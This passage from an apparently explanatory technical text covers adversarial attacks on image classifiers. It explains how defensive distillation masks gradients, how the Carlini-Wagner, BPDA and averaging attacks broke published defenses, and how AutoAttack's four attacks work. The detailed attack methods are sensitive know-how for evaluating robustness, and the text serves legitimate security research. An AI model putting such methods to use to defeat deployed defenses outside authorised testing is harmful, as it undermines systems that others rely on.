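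$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image at that temperature.
3. Train the second network on these probabilities instead of the labels, again at 100.
4. Use the second network to classify new images, at a temperature of 1.

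To give confident answers at a temperature of 100, the second network has to learn logits about 100 times as large as usual, and nothing divides them by 100 when the network is in use. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

Such large logits stop gradient attacks because of rounding. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is

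$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]$$

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 5. The wrong class has a probability of 0.0067, so the two derivatives are −0.0067 and 0.0067, and back-propagation carries them to the pixels. Distillation turns the lead of 5 into 500, and the probability of the wrong class into $e^{-500}$, or about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores a zero, as it would for any lead above about 104. It stores the probability of the correct class as exactly 1, which makes the other derivative zero too. Every pixel then has a gradient of zero, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

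A targeted attack should avoid this problem, because the derivative of $-\log p_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $p_t - 1$, which is close to −1 when the target is very unlikely. But if the software computes $p_t$ first and rounds it to zero, it can't pass back a usable gradient. The L-BFGS attack failed on distilled networks for this kind of reason, and dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax fixes it. The same change didn't fix FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner said they couldn't explain why.

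### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Their own attack avoids the softmax altogether. For a target class $t$, it uses the loss

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

This is positive as long as some other class leads the target. Its derivatives with respect to the two logits involved are 1 and −1, however large the logits are. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far the target must lead before the loss stops rewarding a larger lead, and a value of 0 is enough to change the answer. The whole attack minimizes

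$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\, f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big)$$

over $w$. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any $w$ gives pixel values between 0 and 1. The optimizer therefore never has to clip the image, which can disrupt methods that carry momentum from one step to the next. A binary search sets $c$, as in Tabacof and Valle's version of the L-BFGS attack. Carlini and Wagner built related attacks for the $l_0$ measure and the l-infinity norm.

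The choice of loss mattered even without a defense. On an ordinary MNIST network with randomly chosen target classes, the search found adversarial examples for 44% of images when the loss compared probabilities and for 100% when it compared logits.

On distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the attacks succeeded for every image under all three measures. The distances are more informative than this success rate, because the attacks have no budget and could in principle turn the image into a real member of the target class. For random targets, distillation raised the average l2 length from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the perturbations became about 80% longer, but 0.60 is still only a third of the largest l2 length that an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows.

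In the original evaluation of distillation on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. This looked like good evidence that distillation worked, but raising the temperature also enlarges the logits, so rounding would produce the same trend. Under the new l2 attack, the temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example found.

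An attacker could also fool a distilled network without using its gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples for an ordinary MNIST network and raised $\kappa$ so that this network misclassified them with high confidence. At $\kappa = 40$, nearly all of them transferred to a distilled network.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined a whole conference's defenses. They took the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. (One of them proposed a way to detect adversarial examples and not strictly a defense.) Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, their name for gradient masking that results from the design of a defense and not from what the network learned. They described three forms:

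- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defense contains a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or a numerically unstable one.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defense makes random choices when it classifies an image.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink toward zero or grow enormous in a very long computation, such as a loop that runs a network many times.

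Thermometer encoding is an example of shattering. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Goodfellow helped develop the encoding to break the linearity that he and his colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

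To attack such a defense, Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's answer and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. They called the method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For the threshold $k/10$, the substitute is $\min(\max(x - k/10,\, 0),\, 1)$. When $x = 0.66$, the substitute values are 0.56, 0.46 and so on down to 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding them up recovers the original row, although the paper says to round down, which would give all zeros. The substitute has a slope of 1 at every threshold the pixel exceeds, so the attacker learns which way to move the pixel.

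Many other defenses clean the image with some function $g$ before classifying it. Since $g(x)$ has to stay close to $x$, the attacker can pretend that $g$ has a slope of 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more steps. The substitution should be made only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also made it in the forward pass, the attacks became far weaker or failed completely.

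Random defenses call for averaging. If the defense applies a random transformation $t$ to the image, the attacker wants an image that the network gets wrong for most choices of $t$, and follows the average gradient:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

This method is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. One ImageNet defense resized each picture to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and placed it at random in a frame of 331. This allows about 12,500 combinations, and the defense's authors considered it "computationally impossible" to attack a large number of them. But the attacker only needs a sample large enough to estimate the average. Ten samples per step were enough against another defense, which randomly switched off units inside the network. That defense's authors had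 tested it only with a single gradient step.

When a defense runs a long loop, an attacker can avoid differentiating through it by searching over different variables. Defense-GAN, a defense for MNIST, uses a generator $G$ that turns a short vector $z$ into a digit. It runs many steps of gradient descent to find the generated digit closest to the input, then classifies that digit. Athalye and colleagues searched directly for a $z$ whose digit $G(z)$ was close to the original but misclassified. They found one for every image, with perturbations 1.46 times as long as those needed without the defense. These digits would defeat a version of Defense-GAN that always found the closest digit, but the real version finds it only approximately, and this error moved the images away from the adversarial ones. An attack using BPDA succeeded 45% of the time.

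The table compares the original results for four of the defenses with those of the new attacks.

| Defense | Images | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches or after dropping pixels | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | BPDA and averaging |
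| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | averaging |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image toward more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

Athalye and colleagues reported completely circumventing six of the seven defenses and partly circumventing the seventh, Defense-GAN. The two papers whose defenses did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their claims. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues still had 47% accuracy under attack at 8/255.

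Adding a defense to adversarial training could even reduce robustness. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, well below the result for adversarial training alone. The network had been trained against an attack that often failed, so its training didn't include the examples that a better attack would find. As with the networks that collapsed during one-step training, breaking the linearity hadn't removed the adversarial examples.

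### Warning signs

Some of these failures were visible in the original papers. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced the accuracy of the thermometer-encoded, adversarially trained network to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Athalye and colleagues listed five such symptoms, and Carlini and colleagues built them into a longer checklist in 2019. Most of them are warning signs because an attacker who can do everything another attacker can should do at least as well, but does worse.

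An iterated attack should succeed at least as often as a one-step attack, because it could use its first step to make the FGSM move and then keep the best image it finds. If it succeeds less often, its search must be getting stuck. White-box attackers can also run any black-box attack, so if a black-box attack succeeds more often, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples. Similarly, if 100,000 random points within the budget include an adversarial example where the gradient attack found none, the gradient was a poor guide for the search.

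Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. If an attack's success rate falls as the budget grows, something other than the network's robustness is making it fail. At an l-infinity budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray. The network gives that image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is at most 10%. With no limit, the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so any attack that doesn't reach 100% success is faulty.

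Another check is to double the number of attack steps. If the success rate rises, the attack had not converged. Carlini and colleagues wrote that white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although one defense had required a million.

A failed check shows that the attack is missing adversarial examples, so the reported accuracy is too high, but it doesn't show by how much. Passing every check proves even less, because all the attacks may fail together. For instance, the gradient-free attacks of the time also failed against randomized defenses, which could hide the difference between them and gradient-based attacks. Carlini and colleagues called their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient and warned against following it mechanically. They asked researchers who propose a defense to work out why existing attacks fail against it and then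 to design an adaptive attack, one made for that defense.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each to illustrate a different idea. In every case, their attacks were more successful than those in the original evaluation.

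One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to disrupt the gradient. It replaces the ReLUs in each layer with a rule that keeps the largest outputs, here the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. For example, a layer that keeps only one output would turn (3.0, 2.9, 1.0) into (3.0, 0, 0). If a small change to the image raises the second output to 3.1, the layer passes on (0, 3.1, 0) instead, and everything after it changes abruptly. The gradient at the original image does not reflect this change, because it treats the second output as a constant zero.

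The defense's paper reported CIFAR-10 accuracies of 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255. Its evaluation used gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. Its black-box test relied on transfer from a separately trained copy of the network, which the paper described as the strongest kind. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally and transfer often fails.

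They began with 400 steps of PGD. The loss jumped up and down without any steady progress, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the lead of the correct class along a random direction. It stayed roughly constant, flipped to another level and stayed constant again, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. A gradient describes only the plateau it comes from, so they decided to measure the slope over a wider area, using the values of the loss. An estimate of this kind has the form

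$$g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \big[J(x + \delta_j) - J(x - \delta_j)\big]\, \delta_j$$

where the $\delta_j$ are random perturbations with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 8/255$. If the loss tends to be higher on one side of the image than on the other, the sum points to that side, even if the loss gets there entirely by jumps. (The formula printed in the paper averages gradients instead. That is apparently a slip, since the text describes finite differences and an average of gradients would leave out the jumps.)

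With $M = 20{,}000$ and 100 steps, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. It evaluated the network about two million times per image. As with thermometer encoding, the defense made adversarial training much less effective, although it was supposed to improve it.

The other evaluations failed in more ordinary ways. The table lists five of them, all on CIFAR-10. The budget was about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it was 0.01.

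| Defense | Original evaluation | New attack | Weakness of the original attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble trained to be diverse | 48.4% | 0% | Only 10 steps |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Numerically unstable loss |
| Mixup inference, which blends the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished perturbations, not gradients |
| ME-Net with adversarial training, which drops random pixels and fills them in | 50% | 32% | No averaging over the random choices |
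| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Loss could rise without bringing success closer |

The evaluation of the error-correcting codes should have raised suspicion, because it reported an accuracy of nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The paper that proposed the defense cited the same curve as evidence that it did not rely on gradient masking, since accuracy fell as the budget grew.

Asymmetrical adversarial training is the most instructive case, because Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers had done everything right and expected the defense to hold. It has one detector for each class and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. The developers' adaptive attack maximized the highest score among the wrong classes. But if a perturbation raises all ten scores by the same amount, this objective increases while the prediction stays the same, so the attack could use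 up its budget without getting closer to an error. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn. They maximized its lead over all the other classes and, once it was ahead, maximized its score.

Tramèr and colleagues found that existing techniques were good enough to break these defenses, but that researchers were using them badly, often by reusing an attack that had defeated an earlier defense. Their attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. However, no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

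### What an audit can establish

Each successful attack refutes a specific claim, such as 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but doesn't show that the idea behind the defense is worthless. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the random preprocessing from an ME-Net that hadn't been adversarially trained, they couldn't reduce the remaining network's accuracy below 10%, so training on damaged images had apparently made it slightly robust. The thirteen failures also can't be used to estimate a failure rate for defenses in general, because the researchers picked the papers for variety and not at random.

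An audit provides weaker evidence about the defenses that survive it than about those it breaks. The 37% for asymmetrical adversarial training is still only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, as the 55% was. Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could lower the defense's accuracy much further, because the defense is simple and more steps and restarts lowered it by only about one percentage point. These are reasons for confidence in the attack, but they don't prove that no stronger attack exists. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues has likewise earned its reputation by surviving attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, but adds that it scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other threat models.

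Audits also took much expert work. For each of the thirteen defenses, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and source code, guessed at weaknesses and tried several attacks. In the study of the ICLR 2018 defenses, reimplementing defenses took five times as long as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones, so most claims were never independently checked.

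But some of the mistakes could be corrected without an expert. For the diverse ensemble, tripling the step size lowered the accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps brought it to 10%, and making three attempts per image brought it to 7%. A different type of attack, which starts from a misclassified image far away and moves along the decision boundary toward the original, fooled the model on the remaining images after a few repetitions. A fixed program with sensible step sizes, enough steps, several restarts and more than one kind of attack could have done most of this without anyone studying the defense.

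## How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack is a program that runs four attacks, using the same settings on every network. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two attacks use an improved form of PGD, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one uses no gradients. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

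### Three faults in PGD

PGD uses a fixed step size, and Croce and Hein blame this for many of its failures. With large steps, the search can keep jumping over a maximum, and with small ones it may run out of iterations before it has explored the box of allowed perturbations. With steps of $\epsilon/100$, moving a pixel from one side of the box to the other takes 200 iterations.

PGD also doesn't adapt to the number of iterations, so its first 50 steps are the same whether it will stop there or continue to 1,000. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 iterations with seven step sizes, from $2\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/100$, on four adversarially trained networks. The loss soon stopped rising except with extremely small steps, and those didn't give better results in the end. An attack with 1,000 iterations may therefore be barely stronger than one with 50.

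The third fault is that PGD continues in the same way whether the loss is rising steadily or has not improved for hundreds of steps.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, or APGD, starts with large steps that explore the whole box and shortens them when progress slows. It works as follows:

1. Take one signed gradient step of size $\eta = 2\epsilon$ from the starting point and project the result back into the box. Store whichever of the two points has the higher loss.
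2. In each later iteration, compute a new gradient step and combine it with the previous move:

$$z = P\big(x_k + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k))\big)$$

$$x_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big)$$

3. If the new point has a higher loss than the stored one, store it instead.
4. At certain iterations, called checkpoints, decide whether to halve $\eta$. After halving it, continue from the stored point.
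5. After the last iteration, return the stored point.

Here $P$ is the projection. For the l2 norm, the attack replaces the signs with the gradient divided by its length. The last term in step 2 is the momentum. It adds a quarter of the previous move, which dampens sudden reversals.

The box is $2\epsilon$ wide, so a first step of $2\epsilon$ takes every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one side of it, wherever the search begins. The two-pixel example from the section on iterated attacks shows why this helps. There, PGD with a step of 2 started at (−2, 1) and got stuck at (−3, 3), where the wrong class was still 5.5 behind. From the same start, Auto-PGD uses a step of 6:

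| Step | Signs of the gradient | $z$ | New perturbation | Lead of the wrong class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (+, +) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | −8.5 |
| 2 | (−, −) | (−3, −3) | (−0.25, −1) | −11.9 |
| 3 | (+, +) | (3, 3) | (1.38, 1) | −6.9 |
| 4 | (+, −) | (3, −3) | (3, −1.5) | 0.5 |
| 5 | (+, −) | (3, −3) | (3, −3) | 3.5 |

The second step gives a worse result, but the search can leave the corner where it began and finds an adversarial example at the fourth step.

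At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles. For example, the loss might rise slightly for three steps and fall back on the fourth, repeatedly. Three quarters of the steps would then count as progress, even though the search never found a better point.

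The intervals between checkpoints are fixed shares of the total number of iterations. The first share is $d_1 = 0.22$, and each later one follows from the one before it:

$$d_{j+1} = \max(d_j - 0.03,\; 0.06)$$

With 100 iterations, the first interval is 22 steps long. Each later interval is three steps shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of six, so the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack keeps its initial step size at iteration 22 only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raised the loss. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the step size would fall from 16/255 to 0.0625/255 if the attack halved it at every checkpoint.

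The intervals grow in proportion to the number of iterations, so an attack with more iterations explores for longer before it settles. Croce and Hein found that the loss then rose more slowly but ended higher.

They also compared Auto-PGD with PGD on 43 networks trained to resist l-infinity attacks, giving both 100 iterations and five restarts. They ran PGD with three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and chose the best of the six versions for each network after seeing the results. This gave PGD an advantage over using a single setting, but Auto-PGD still found more adversarial examples on 32 of the 43 networks when both attacks used the cross-entropy loss.

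However, the average gain was small. Auto-PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the best single version of PGD, which used momentum and a step of $\epsilon/4$. Auto-PGD did worse mainly on networks where PGD worked best with the extreme step of $2\epsilon$. Croce and Hein suspect that those networks have masked gradients, and that PGD with such large steps is close to a random search with some guidance.

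### Why cross-entropy fails on large logits

A better step size doesn't help if the loss gives no usable gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y)$$

Each wrong class contributes to the gradient a direction that raises its logit relative to the correct one, weighted by its probability. Multiplying all the logits by a number $\alpha > 0$ doesn't change the label the network gives any image. But if the correct class's logit was originally $m$ above the next highest, each wrong class now has a probability of at most $e^{-\alpha m}$. The gradient also gains a factor of $\alpha$, but for large $\alpha$ this is far too small to make up for the exponential decrease.

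The computer then rounds the gradient to zero and the attack stalls, as with defensive distillation. But a network can also develop large logits that nobody intended as a defense.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. They ran 100 iterations of PGD with a budget of 0.031, first on the original network and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original network, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits made the attack much more successful, even though it doesn't change the network's predictions. Auto-PGD has the same weakness when it uses cross-entropy. It reduced this network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, whereas Auto-PGD with the loss described next reduced it to 41.16%.

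Cross-entropy also doesn't measure how close the network is to an error. Suppose that in a ten-class problem the network gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. It classifies the image correctly, yet the loss is 1.66. If a second image's correct class has a probability of 0.45 and a single wrong class has 0.55, the network misclassifies it with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would select the first image.

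### The difference of logits ratio

Croce and Hein therefore introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{z_w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $w$ is the wrong class with the highest logit, and $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, \dots$ are the logits sorted from largest to smallest. The numerator is the logit of $w$ minus the logit of the correct class, as in the Carlini-Wagner loss. The denominator is the largest logit minus the third-largest.

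Take logits of (10, 8, 3), with the first class correct. The loss is

$$\frac{8 - 10}{10 - 3} = -\frac{2}{7} \approx -0.286$$

Multiplying the logits by 100 gives $-200/700$, which is the same number. Adding 50 to each logit also leaves the result unchanged, because the formula uses only differences between logits. With cross-entropy, the same multiplication would reduce the runner-up's probability from about 0.12 to about $10^{-87}$, which a 32-bit number can't represent.

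The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 when the network is right and is positive only when it is wrong. An attack can raise the loss slightly by lowering the third-largest logit, which brings the network no closer to an error. For logits of 10, 8 and 3, where the first belongs to the correct class, the derivatives of the loss are −0.102, 0.143 and −0.041. The loss is therefore most sensitive to the two largest logits, and the effect of the third shrinks to zero as those two become equal.

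The formula needs at least three classes. With only two, there is no third logit, and using the second one in the denominator would make the loss exactly −1 for every correctly classified image, so its gradient would be zero. A similar problem arises when the attack targets a particular class $t$. If only the numerator changed, to $z_t - z_y$, and the target had the third-largest logit, the loss would again be exactly −1 for every correctly classified image. The targeted version therefore uses a different denominator:

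$$\text{Targeted DLR} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

With logits of (10, 8, 3, 1) and the third class as the target, the targeted loss is $-7/8$, and raising the target's logit increases it. The targeted version needs at least four classes.

On the 43 networks, replacing cross-entropy with the untargeted DLR loss lowered the average accuracy under Auto-PGD from 54.00% to 48.53%, a much larger gain than Auto-PGD's improvement over the best fixed step size. The Carlini-Wagner loss was nearly as effective, at 49.46%. Multiplying that loss by a constant does not change the signs of its gradient, so ordinary rescaling should not weaken it either, though Croce and Hein point out that an extreme factor could in principle mask its gradient. Their stronger argument for DLR is that, on individual networks, the Carlini-Wagner loss was up to 21 percentage points worse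 and never more than 5 points better.

### FAB: following the decision boundary

Both versions of Auto-PGD look for any error within the budget. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2019) introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, looks for the nearest one, as the L-BFGS search did. It treats the network as linear around the current point $x_k$. On this approximation, the distance to the boundary between the correct class $y$ and a wrong class $l$ is

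$$\frac{|z_l - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_l - \nabla_x z_y\|_q}$$

with $q = 2$ for the l2 norm and $q = 1$ for the l-infinity norm. FAB picks the wrong class with the nearest boundary. It then finds the closest points on that boundary to both the current point and the original image, keeping all pixel values within their valid range, and moves to a weighted average of the two.

For a two-dimensional example with the l2 norm, put the original image at (0, 0), the current point at (8, 4) and the approximate boundary along the line at height 5. One iteration goes as follows:

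1. The closest boundary points are (8, 5) for the current point and (0, 5) for the original, at distances of 1 and 5.
2. The weight of the original's boundary point is $1/(1+5) \approx 0.17$, but FAB caps it at 0.1. The average is $0.9 \times (8, 5) + 0.1 \times (0, 5) = (7.2, 5)$.
3. Because the linear approximation is rarely exact, FAB makes both moves 5% longer, which takes it just past the line to (7.2, 5.07).
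4. If the network misclassifies this point, FAB records its distance from the original, 8.8, and goes 10% of the way back toward the original, to (6.48, 4.56).

The next iteration computes a new linear approximation at (6.48, 4.56). If the boundary is straight, the sideways distance shrinks by nearly a fifth with each iteration and the search approaches (0, 5), the nearest point at which the answer can change. DeepFool uses the same kind of approximation, but it doesn't move its steps back toward the original input, and it stops at the first error.

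After the last iteration, FAB refines the best adversarial example by searching the line between it and the original image. It estimates where the two classes have equal scores, checks that point and repeats the estimate on the shorter segment, three times in all. (The published formula for the estimate adds two quantities in the denominator where it should subtract them.)

FAB needs no step size, because the estimated distance to the boundary determines how far to move. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect it either, because this multiplies the numerator and denominator of the distance formula by the same number. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with large logits, which Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss instead of adversarial training. At a budget of 8/255, PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 90.2%. After they divided the logits by a million, PGD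 reduced accuracy to 12.9% with a step of $\epsilon/10$ and 2.5% with a step of $\epsilon/2$. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% on the original network.

FAB isn't always stronger than PGD. With 100 restarts each on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FAB reduced average accuracy to 35.57% for l2 perturbations, while PGD reduced it to 44.94%. For l-infinity perturbations, the two attacks were close, at 45.47% for FAB and 46.07% for PGD. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly better for both norms.

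The original form of FAB needs the gradient of every logit in each iteration. For an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes and 150,528 inputs, these gradients contain about 150 million numbers per image. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version, which considers only the boundary between the correct class and one chosen wrong class. Any error counts as a success, even if the network predicts a third class.

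### Square Attack: random search without gradients

Auto-PGD and FAB both depend on gradients, so a defense that makes the gradients useless can defeat both. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proposed a black-box attack that needs only the network's class scores. The attack tries random changes to the input and keeps those that reduce the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class.

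In the l-infinity version, the attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, it shifts each of the three color values by either $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. Convolutional networks are especially sensitive to this pattern. One iteration then consists of these steps:

1. Take the side length of the square from a fixed schedule and choose a random position.
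2. For each color, choose $2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ at random and add it to all the values in the square.
3. Clip the result to the budget and the valid pixel range.
4. Run the network once. Keep the change if the lead of the correct class has fallen, and otherwise undo it.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 8 pixel steps and the attack adds 16 to the red values in a square. Values that were 8 below their originals are now 8 above. Values that were already 8 above would end up 24 above, but clipping returns them to 8. Every red value in the square is therefore 8 above its original, the maximum allowed, unless the pixel range prevents it.

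The squares shrink as the search goes on, much as the steps do in Auto-PGD. In AutoAttack, each square initially covers 80% of the image, and the attack halves this share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 iterations. For a CIFAR-10 image, the side length falls from 29 pixels to 20, 14, 10, 7, 5 and 4.

Square perturbations work well against convolutional networks because a convolutional filter computes each output from a small square window. To change that output as much as possible, the attack should perturb the whole window. If it can change 36 pixels, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 complete 3-by-3 windows, a 4-by-9 rectangle contains 14, and a 3-by-12 rectangle contains only 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of pixels, the shapes closest to a square contain the most windows.

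They also measured how much each choice matters, using an ordinary ImageNet network and a budget of 0.05:

| Shape of the change | Signs | Starting perturbation | Average number of queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered pixels | random for each value | stripes | 401 |
| Square | random for each value | stripes | 153 |
| Rectangle | one per color | stripes | 93 |
| Square | one per color | random | 91 |
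| Square | one per color | stripes | 73 |

All five versions eventually fooled the network on every image, so the experiment shows only a difference in speed. But speed matters in AutoAttack because the attack has a fixed number of queries and robust networks are harder to fool.

The best evidence that Square Attack works despite masked gradients comes from an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against l-infinity perturbations. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with l2 perturbations of length 2.5. PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% accuracy, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%, so the PGD result greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

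The l2 version limits the perturbation's norm over the whole image, so a change in one part affects how much the rest can change. It picks two square windows at random, removes the perturbation from one and uses the norm this frees to strengthen the perturbation in the other.

### Putting the four attacks together

The standard version of AutoAttack runs the attacks in this order:

| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run | Passes through the network |
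| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy (APGD-CE) | 1 | 100 iterations | 200 |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 9, one per target | 100 iterations | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9, one per target | 100 iterations | about 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

Auto-PGD needs a forward and a backward pass in each iteration. FAB also needs a second forward pass in each iteration to check whether it has found an error, while Square Attack needs only forward passes. An image that withstands all the attacks takes about 9,700 passes.

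The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein chose targeted attacks after comparing them with untargeted ones that had five random restarts. Targeting made Auto-PGD with the DLR loss stronger in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. On MNIST, the untargeted attacks usually did better, but Square Attack was stronger than both. Croce and Hein kept cross-entropy untargeted because researchers commonly use it that way and it worked best against randomized defenses.

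AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly before the attack and after all four attacks. If $s_a(n)$ is 1 when attack $a$ causes an error on image $n$, and also when the network gets the unmodified image wrong, the reported robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\prod_{a=1}^{4}\big(1 - s_a(n)\big)$$

Carlini and colleagues recommended this image-by-image count, which lets the program save time. Once an attack has succeeded on an image, further attacks on it cannot change the count, so AutoAttack passes only the remaining images to the next attack.

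In *Less is More*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured what each stage contributes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three networks with strong adversarial training, the whole sequence averaged about 5,750 to 6,700 passes per image at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. FAB and Square Attack accounted for about three quarters of the running time but together raised the share of successful attacks by at most about 0.2 percentage points. On a fourth network, whose defense obfuscates gradients, Square Attack alone raised that share by about 10 points.

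Melis and colleagues conclude that the first two attacks are usually enough for networks that don't obfuscate gradients. But people evaluating a new defense often don't know whether it obfuscates gradients, and the later attacks help them find out. A large improvement from Square Attack is one of the warning signs researchers had already listed for masked gradients.

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks by hand. Liu, Peng and Tang automated the choice in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and number of iterations that together gain the most new successes per iteration. As in AutoAttack, an ensemble succeeds on an input if any of its attacks does, so another attack can add fewer new successes as the ensemble grows. Because of these diminishing returns, the method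 provably reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same candidate attacks and total number of iterations.

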